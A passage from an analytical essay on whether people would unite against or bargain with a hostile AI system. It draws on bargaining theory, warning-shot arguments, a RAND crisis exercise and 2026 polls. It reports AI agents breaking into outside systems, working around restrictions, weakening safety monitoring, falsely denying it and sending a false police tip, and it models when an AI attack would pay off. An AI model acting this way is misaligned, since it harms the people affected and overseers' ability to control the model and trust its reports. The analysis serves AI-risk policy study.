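This also means that a peaceful system is not necessarily safe. Mohseni stresses that bargaining guarantees people only what they would get if talks failed, which may be less than they had before AI. The same reasoning limits Salib and Goldstein's proposal, because the right to trade restrains a system only while future trade is worth more to it than what it could take. They set aside the most capable systems, which might need nothing from us. Mohseni's bleakest results assume that the system can always use more resources. A system with modest goals, as in the argument here, may give up much less by leaving people alone.

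Great power makes assurances hard to believe even between states. In *Goliath's Curse*, Sechser (2010) examines why threats against much weaker states so often fail. In the model, the target fears that giving in will earn it a reputation for appeasing aggressors. The challenger could offset this fear by demanding less or offering something in return, but military strength worsens the information problems that make this hard. People facing a hostile AI system would have similar fears, since they might expect it to return with new demands and other systems to learn from its success.

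An AI system vastly more powerful than people could later take whatever it left them today, so they would have little reason to believe its promises even if it had never been violent. Violence would therefore barely reduce their trust in it. Abrahms's argument works only if the attacker has some trust to lose, so it gives such a system no reason for restraint.

AI systems might find new ways to make promises credible. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) gives the example of a system that commits itself to erasing any private information it receives. But a system that can commit itself to keeping a promise can also commit itself to carrying out a threat, which would make extortion easier. Mohseni thinks such an arrangement is most likely to work if people set it up while they still have leverage. A system that agrees to it later will have more power over the terms and may be able to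 outwit whoever enforces them.

### The dispute over warning shots

A warning shot is an AI-related event, short of catastrophe, that could make people take extreme risks seriously and act. If one came early enough, people might unite before any system was strong enough to defeat them. Some writers on AI risk expect this, because the first system to attack will probably have overestimated its chances.

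To see why, suppose that several hostile systems would each need 60 months to prepare a successful attack. Their estimates of this time are right on average but vary, with a standard deviation of 12 months. Each attacks when it thinks it is ready, so the first attack comes from the system with the lowest estimate. On average, the lowest estimate will be about 21 months with 1,000 systems, 42 months with ten, and 50 months with three. In each case, the first attack would probably come too early and fail.

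This reasoning depends on the systems making their mistakes independently. A thousand copies of one model might all make the same estimate, and would then count as one system. Cautious systems might also wait until they were almost certain to win. If AI improved quickly, a later system with better judgement might be ready before they acted. But a system that expected people to replace it soon would have little reason to wait, even if its chances were poor.

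*Will there be warning shots?*, part of the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, accepts that smaller disasters may come first but cautions against relying on them as warnings. It argues that a superintelligence able to kill everyone would not make a mistake clumsy enough to let people stop it. Any warning would have to come from a much weaker system, and people might draw the wrong lesson from it. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, AI companies might conclude that the danger was AI in the wrong hands and hurry to build better defences. If the terrorist had tricked the system into helping, they might say that a more intelligent one would have seen through the trick.

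The supplement cites how little people reacted to earlier signs. Around 2010, some argued that people would surely take notice if an AI system ever lied to its makers or tried to escape. By August 2025 researchers had seen systems do both, though the escape attempts were rare and took place in contrived tests. The public mostly showed little concern. (This was before the incidents of 2026.) Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that developers would learn much from a failure. After a fire killed the crew of Apollo 1 in 1967, NASA's engineers could work out the probable causes and redesign the spacecraft, but AI developers don't understand their systems well enough to do the same.

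In two precedents from the supplement, the response to a disaster depended more on what people were already prepared to do than on what the event showed. Governments did not ban research that makes viruses more dangerous after the COVID-19 pandemic, even though scientists could not rule out a laboratory accident as its cause. By contrast, after September 11 the United States overthrew the government of Iraq, which had almost nothing to do with the attacks, because some officials already wanted to. A minor AI disaster might likewise lead to a ban on superintelligence if enough politicians already wanted one.

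Both sides of this dispute could be right. Flawed systems may well attack early and fail, and people may still misunderstand what happened. The argument about unity depends mostly on whether people see the attack as the act of a hostile system. If they blame a faulty product or a human criminal, they may demand better products or more police, and the next system will face a world no more united than before.

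Several conditions have to hold before a disaster leads people to restrain AI development. It has to come early enough to leave time for a response. It has to make a strong impression, happen suddenly enough that people don't get used to it, and surprise them enough to change their minds. They have to blame AI for it and turn against further development, rather than call for more AI as a defence. Someone must also have a workable policy ready.

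If someone started a pandemic with AI's help, it would certainly alarm people, but they might not blame AI. Scientists still disagree about where COVID-19 came from, and for a future disease they would also have to show that AI had made a difference. Meanwhile, doctors would probably want to use more AI to find a treatment.

Attacks on computer networks are sometimes easier to trace to AI, but people are used to hearing about them. In 2015 hackers cut power to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours, and few people other than security specialists remember it. The 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company, did no physical damage but is much better known because it led to shortages and queues at petrol stations. If a rival state carried out such an attack with AI, the public would probably rally against that state and pay little attention to the technology.

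### When disasters have led to international action

Past disasters give some idea of when countries cooperate in response to one. In 1979, a nuclear reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The United States reformed its nuclear industry, but other countries mostly treated the accident as an American problem, and no treaty followed. In April 1986, a reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded and spread radioactive fallout across Europe. Within five months, governments had negotiated two binding conventions, one on giving early notice of nuclear accidents and the other on helping the countries affected.

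The harm from Chernobyl crossed borders, and its source was clear once the Soviet Union admitted the accident. Both sides in the Cold War also belonged to the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose staff could draft a treaty quickly. These conditions don't guarantee a treaty. After the 2011 Fukushima accident, which got the same maximum severity rating, governments agreed only on a non-binding plan.

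Action on the ozone layer began without any sudden disaster. Two chemists warned in 1974 that common industrial gases could destroy it, and manufacturers resisted regulation for a decade. Scientists reported a hole in the layer over Antarctica in 1985, and governments agreed to the Montreal Protocol in 1987. By that time the United Nations Environment Programme had done preparatory work for a treaty, and the chemical company DuPont had developed substitutes it could sell at a profit.

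COVID-19 did far more immediate harm than any of these, but the World Health Organization's members took more than three years to negotiate a pandemic agreement. They adopted it in 2025 without the United States, and it has no direct means of enforcement. Countries had argued over the origin of the virus and competed for vaccines.

These cases are too few to show which condition matters most, but the amount of harm clearly doesn't predict the response very well. An AI disaster might look more like COVID-19 than Chernobyl, because its cause could be hard to establish, the leading countries are rivals in AI, and no international body has both the technical knowledge and the trust that the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 1986.

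None of these disasters had an attacker, so they can show how people cooperate with each other but not whether people would bargain with an enemy. A hostile AI system might unite countries more easily than radiation did, because the countries would share an enemy. But a company in some country would have built it, and other governments might blame that country first.

A system deciding whether to attack would have to guess how people would respond. If it expected governments to spend the first weeks accusing each other, it would estimate its chance of success as closer to 0.6 than to 0.3. Governments could lower that estimate by agreeing beforehand on how to investigate an attack and respond together, as long as the system knew about the agreement and believed they would keep it.

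## How officials and the public have reacted to harmful acts by AI

If an AI system attacked, governments would first have to work out who was responsible. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-hour RAND Corporation exercise on how American officials might handle this, run four times over two months from spring 2025. In each run, 11 to 14 players acted as the senior committee that advises the president on national security. In the scenario, a cyberattack on self-driving vehicles, drones, robots and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, similar attacks were happening worldwide, and nobody knew who was behind them.

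The players' preferred response depended on whom they blamed. They regarded a Chinese attack as an act of war and wanted to move quickly to prevent Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If an AI system had acted on its own, they wanted to work with China at once to lock down networks and stop the system from spreading. They saw these responses as incompatible, since the United States could hardly mobilise against China while asking for its help. Some steps, such as isolating data centres that the attacker might have entered, made sense whoever was responsible.

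This matters for the argument that fear of a united humanity would deter a hostile system. In the earlier example, an attack had a 0.3 chance of success against a united world and 0.6 against a divided one, and peaceful means were worth 0.54. Suppose that people unite only if they identify the system as the attacker, which happens with probability *q*. The attack's chance of success is then 0.6 − 0.3*q*, which is more than 0.54 only if *q* is below 0.2. So in this example even a modest chance of being identified would deter the system, but a system that expected people to blame China would have little reason to fear that they would unite against it.

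People would also have to identify the attacker in time. In the second half of the exercise, set a week later, the players learned that AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) had escaped human control and launched the attack. By then the agents had spread through computer systems around the world and begun to take over factories. Many players thought an effective response might be nearly impossible.

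### An attacker with no known motives

Once they knew the attacker was an AI, the players in all four runs wanted to counterattack, but they weren't sure how. Their ideas ranged from cutting off a single infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics. In every run they also said that international cooperation, including with China, was vital, and wished the two governments had already set up a private channel for such a crisis.

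The players had united against the agents, but not completely. They still worried that China or another state would exploit the crisis, and wanted ways to deter this. In every run, at least some players also wanted to develop more AI to defend against attacks by AI.

Smith and colleagues say little about what the players thought the agents wanted. In the scenario, the agents had no known motives and never communicated, so the players had to guess at their goals. The players said they needed to understand such a system's motives better to communicate with it. They also wanted to know whether an attack like this was deliberate or accidental. Smith and colleagues mention no offer to the agents and no discussion of what the agents might accept.

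So the players chose to fight without first deciding that the agents wanted to destroy the United States. This differs from Abrahms's sequence, in which people infer extreme aims and therefore refuse to bargain. The agents had asked for nothing, so there was nothing to concede, and they were doing so much damage that the players had reason to fight them whatever their aims. The players also said that not knowing whether more attacks were coming would push them towards more aggressive responses. This fear of further harm doesn't require any belief about the attacker's motives.

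People asked how to talk to the agents, which they would have had less reason to do if they had felt certain that the agents wanted them dead.

These exercises are weak evidence about how a real government would behave. Only 17 of the 50 players were current or former officials, and 11 of those took part in the same run. The other players were analysts and researchers. The designers prepared the courses of action that the players discussed, which may have shaped the players' recommendations. In the second half, the designers also told the players as a fact that AI agents were responsible, whereas real officials would probably get a disputed estimate.

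The scenario also had only one kind of attacker. To test Abrahms's argument, RAND could run a version in which the agents offer to withdraw in return for something limited, such as a data centre of their own, and vary whether they have killed anyone. If players were willing to discuss the offer only when nobody had died, that would support the argument much more directly.

Players in two of the runs also discussed how the public would react. Some thought the government might ask civilians to help, perhaps even by destroying dangerous machines. Others feared that people would wreck equipment the country needed and make the damage worse. They agreed that the government needed a plan for talking to the public, but did not agree on what it should ask people to do.

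### Whether people see intent in a machine

Experiments suggest that people can see motives almost anywhere. In 1944 Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed students a short film of two triangles and a circle moving around a box. Nearly all the students described the shapes as living beings with motives, such as a bully chasing a couple. People who see motives in triangles could easily see them in an AI system that makes plans and writes in sentences.

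People may not judge an AI system as they would a person. In *How Humans Judge Machines* (2021), César Hidalgo and colleagues gave Americans scenarios in which either a person or a machine did the same thing. Participants tended to judge humans by their intentions and machines by the outcome. Someone who thinks this way could be furious about the harm an AI system caused without drawing any conclusion about its aims. These results may not hold for newer systems, because AI agents in 2026 act with much less human direction than most machines people knew in 2021.

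*Could a Rising Robot Workforce Make Humans Less Prejudiced?* (Jackson, Castelo and Gray, 2020) reports six studies, with more than 3,300 people, on whether a threat from machines brings people together. Reminding people that robots were taking over more work made them less prejudiced against other races and religions, and more willing to accept members of those groups as leaders or relatives. In an economic simulation, it also led them to pay workers from different groups more equally. The researchers' explanation was that thinking about robots makes people see all humans as one group.

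The closest thing to experimental support for the idea that people would unite against a hostile AI system comes from studies in which people felt closer to other people when robots competed for jobs. However, the robots in these studies didn't attack anyone, and feeling closer to other people is much less than agreeing with their governments on a joint defence.

Concern about automation can also accompany hostility between people. In *Concerns About Automation and Negative Sentiment Toward Immigration* (2020), Monica Gamez-Djokic and Adam Waytz found that Americans and Europeans who worried more about automation had more negative attitudes towards immigrants. Both findings could hold if people draw together when they see machines as a rival group, but turn on each other when they see machines as making jobs scarce. If so, the effect of an AI attack might depend on whether people saw the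 system as an enemy or as one more cause of economic trouble.

### The incidents that companies disclosed in 2026

Real AI systems have done nothing like what RAND imagined, but in 2026 several companies reported that their agents had broken into other organisations' computers or evaded restrictions. In most of these incidents, an agent working on an assigned task met an obstacle and did something it had no permission to do. None of the incidents was a campaign against people, and the systems made no demands.

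According to Sparke Helmore's *Autonomous AI and unauthorised access*, OpenAI reported on 21 July that an agent had left a closed test environment and broken into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This was the first harmful act by an AI to draw wide attention.

Another OpenAI agent had already entered an Australian government portal, but the public did not yet know. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages that a minister released to parliament. On 19 June the agent, which was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, was researching medical spending. It tried and failed to get non-public data from one Australian agency. It then got into a portal that publishes statistics about Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and took both public and non-public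 data.

OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, during a review of billions of past test and training runs. OpenAI did not tell the Australian agency that runs Medicare until 10 September, when it emailed an address meant for tips from the public. The prime minister's office heard about the incident nine days later. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records or other personal information, deleted data or kept its access.

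By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaviour by its agents, most from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). A few days later it described two cases in which agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI suggested that the agents might have been too persistent, but said it had no satisfying explanation.

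Anthropic examined similar cases in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published in September 2026. On four occasions, its Claude models had broken into outside systems during security tests. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a setup error had connected them to the real internet. The company blamed the incidents partly on this error, but it also judged that the models had pursued their tasks recklessly and given too little weight to signs that the systems were real. It found no attempt by the models to hide what they had done.

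In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described unintended actions by AI models on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. Most often, a model had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. In one case, a model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder, and the tip was marked as spam. Anthropic considered the effects of these actions minimal, but it cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

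The companies had an interest in presenting these incidents as mistakes, though Anthropic's criticism of its own models makes its account more believable. If the explanations are right, the incidents reveal little about the systems' ultimate aims, because people had set the tasks. But they do show that the systems sometimes ignored limits that got in the way. People might sensibly doubt that such a system would keep a promise even if they thought its goals were harmless, just as they might doubt an armed group with limited aims but few scruples.

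### Who got the blame

The Australian government mainly blamed OpenAI. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach on 24 September after a phone call with the company's chief executive, Sam Altman. AsiaOne's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026) reports that Albanese objected to how long OpenAI took to tell the government and to how it did so. An inquiry would consider whether OpenAI could face criminal charges and why Australia's own security agencies had missed the breach. OpenAI said that its models "took actions we did not intend".

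Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, talked more about the agent itself, comparing the data to something behind a low fence that the agent had climbed without being asked. But he concluded that companies were developing the technology without safeguards, not that the agent had hostile aims. Albanese assumed that the research into medical spending had a commercial purpose.

The government's language was sometimes harsher than this. In a November press release quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), it said "a rogue AI agent" had "infiltrated government websites". Those words would suit an enemy, but the policies the government announced the same day dealt with companies. It accepted all 18 recommendations of an official review, including one to consider making companies report AI safety incidents within a fixed time. The review also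 raised the possibility of a "failure to prevent" offence.

*Australia plans AI safety regulator after OpenAI agent breach* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the government also promised to create an AI safety regulator and require companies to report hacks. The new standards would cover every leading AI developer that wanted to operate in Australia, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Australia To Launch AI Safety Regulator After OpenAI's Breach of Government Portal* (2026). The breach would therefore affect companies that had nothing to do with it, much as sabotage by one AI assistant lowered people's opinion of others in the experiments by Manoli and colleagues.

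There were good reasons to hold OpenAI responsible. It had run an agent without the usual safeguards, and it reported the breach about a month after recording it. A company can also pay a fine or change its practices, whereas it isn't clear what punishing the agent would achieve. Australian officials could have thought the agent had the worst possible motives and still turned to the same laws, so their choice to target the company is weak evidence of what they thought the agent wanted.

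Their response also drew on older concerns. The breach came during arguments about data centres and Australia's relations with American technology companies, according to The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI* (2026). In July, an expert quoted by the science news site Scimex had said of an earlier incident that the headline was "rogue AI" but that "the real story is economics, geopolitics and governance". Days before that incident, Albanese had announced a new Office of AI and warned against relying on foreign companies for Australia's sovereignty. As with the disasters discussed earlier, the breach helped advance policies that some people already wanted.

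The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers from unfair and deceptive business practices, began investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the summer. It confirmed in mid-October that it had subpoenaed both companies, reportedly for documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). Under consumer law, the FTC can investigate whether a company misled or mistreated its customers without determining what the company's product was trying to do.

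### What the public thought before and after

Americans were turning against AI before any of these disclosures. Axios' *An AI hate wave is here*, from May 2026, describes anger about jobs, electricity prices, the environment and the rich getting richer. In YouGov's polls, the share with a negative view of AI had risen from 34 per cent to just over 50 per cent in three years. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) found that 39 per cent thought AI did more harm than good, up from 31 per cent in 2025 but close to the 40 per cent recorded in 2023. Seventy-nine per cent expected it to reduce the number of jobs.

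People also wanted to keep control of AI before they heard about the break-ins. In a survey on 10 and 11 June for the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), 86 per cent of likely voters agreed that the most powerful systems should have a guaranteed off switch, and only 6 per cent disagreed. True support may be lower, because the institute used volunteers from online panels and people tend to agree with statements in polls.

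Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is the most useful baseline because most of the same people answered both rounds, in February and March and in June and July. The second round ended two days before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. Between the rounds, opposition to building data centres nearby rose from 49 to 61 per cent, while the share who expected AI to have a negative effect on the country barely changed, from 42 to 39 per cent. Opposition to part of the AI industry could therefore grow quickly without a rogue agent in the news or more pessimism about AI overall.

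Four later polls came out after some of the incidents were public. A survey by the polling firm Data for Progress, reported by Common Dreams, asked about a bill to ban superintelligent AI. The others are CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, an Associated Press poll described by Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, and Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The table sets the American polls against the disclosures:

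| Poll | Date in 2026 | Incidents already public | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annenberg | 17 February – 20 March | None of those above | 42% expect AI to affect the US negatively |
| Economist/YouGov | May | None of those above | Over 70% say AI is advancing too quickly |
| AI Policy Institute | 10–11 June | None of those above | 86% want a guaranteed off switch |
| Annenberg | 16 June – 19 July | None of those above | 39% expect AI to affect the US negatively |
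| Data for Progress | Apparently early September | Hugging Face; Anthropic's first cases | 68% support a pause and a ban on superintelligence |
| CBS News | Published 18 September | Hugging Face; Anthropic's four test cases | Most want to slow AI down but not stop it |
| Associated Press | 24–28 September | The same, and the Medicare breach | 64% say AI is developing too fast |
| Quinnipiac | Published 30 September | The same, though some interviews may predate the Medicare news | 53% expect AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives |

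These polls don't show a clear change after the disclosures. The share who thought AI was moving too fast was, if anything, lower in late September than in May, although the two pollsters used different samples and wording. Quinnipiac provides a better comparison because it had asked the same question in March, and it found little change. But that question was about daily life, and someone might fear a distant catastrophe more without expecting AI to do them more harm day to day.

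Fear of such a catastrophe was widespread. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 73 per cent of respondents were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. CBS News found that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. We can't tell how much of this fear came from the incidents, because we have no earlier answers to the same questions. Many people had also just heard warnings from AI researchers. Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic that month and accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, called the risk from present models low, but put the chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent.

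Quinnipiac's poll comes closest to measuring whom people blamed. Even after a summer of news about rogue AI agents, 52 per cent of Americans were more worried about humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33 per cent were more worried about AI agents doing so on their own. Seventy-four per cent had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

None of these polls covered what people thought the AI systems wanted, so they can't test the second step of Abrahms's argument. They also didn't cover whether people would concede anything to an AI system, though the responses to the off-switch question suggest how such a poll might turn out. Almost nobody supported a promise not to shut an AI system down even before the incidents, so a system that used force to win one could hardly reduce support much further. Support for a modest demand, such as a right to own property, would have more room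 to fall, but pollsters would have to measure it before an attack.

Support for the president also did not surge as it had after September 11. In the Associated Press poll, 67 per cent disapproved of how President Donald Trump was handling AI. But the incidents were a poor test of a rally effect, because they did little damage and the companies usually disclosed them weeks or months later. People learned that the company had already dealt with the problem, which is less alarming than watching an attack unfold.

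### How far people agreed on a response

Democrats and Republicans agreed on keeping AI under human control. In the June survey, 88 per cent of Democrats and 83 per cent of Republicans wanted the off switch. In the Associated Press poll, about eight in ten adults, including most Democrats and most Republicans, said it was very or extremely important that the government keep AI under human control.

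Democrats and Republicans differed more about how fast AI should develop. In May, 77 per cent of Democrats and 68 per cent of Republicans thought it was moving too quickly. In late September, about three quarters of Democrats thought so, but only about half of Republicans did. The question's wording differed, so the gap may not have widened, but there is no sign that the disclosures closed it. About four in ten adults trusted neither party on AI.

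Around the start of September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the bill that Data for Progress asked about in its poll. The bill, which Congress has not passed, would ban systems that surpass human thinking and can resist being shut down, and would halt advanced AI development until a new regulator had set rules. In the poll, 72 per cent of Democrats and 63 per cent of Republicans supported it.

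That support may be less firm than it looks, because people's answers depend heavily on the alternatives they are offered. In the AI Policy Institute's June survey, 63 per cent preferred a temporary ban on more powerful AI to no regulation. But when the alternative was mandatory safety standards, only 21 per cent chose the ban and 66 per cent chose the standards. When Quinnipiac offered several choices in September, 30 per cent wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47 per cent wanted them to slow down. Most Americans seem to have wanted tighter control of AI, but not a halt to the development of more powerful systems.

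Some company leaders also asked for restraint. In September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slowdown, and Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk supported the call. On 23 September, heads of major AI companies asked the United Nations to help regulate the technology. In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* proposed laws that would require outside testing and let the government block risky training. But David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that companies were trying to write the rules in their own favour (Axios, *AI leaders beg*, 2026). Because the public has so little trust in AI companies, the accusation could be persuasive even if the plan is good.

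Trump's position shifted back and forth. On 14 September he called the fear that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press. Three weeks later he announced a task force on superintelligence. In early November he told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, Reuters reported. On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI had bad elements that needed careful management, but that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg. The incidents may have influenced him, but so may the polls and the midterm elections, in which data centres had become a major issue.

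In 2026 Trump gave competition with China as a reason not to slow AI development, even though companies were reporting that their own agents had got out of control. In the RAND exercises, by contrast, the players wanted Chinese help as soon as they knew that an AI was responsible. In the Associated Press poll, slightly fewer than half of adults considered it very important for the government to promote competition with China, while far more said the same about human control of AI.

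RAND's players were facing an attack that had already killed people and was still spreading, so working with China could help them immediately. Slowing AI development in 2026, by contrast, meant giving up an immediate advantage to reduce a danger that many officials thought was remote or exaggerated. Governments that could not agree to slow down might still unite against an AI system that was killing people. But unless they set one up first, they would lack the private channel that RAND's players wished someone had created.
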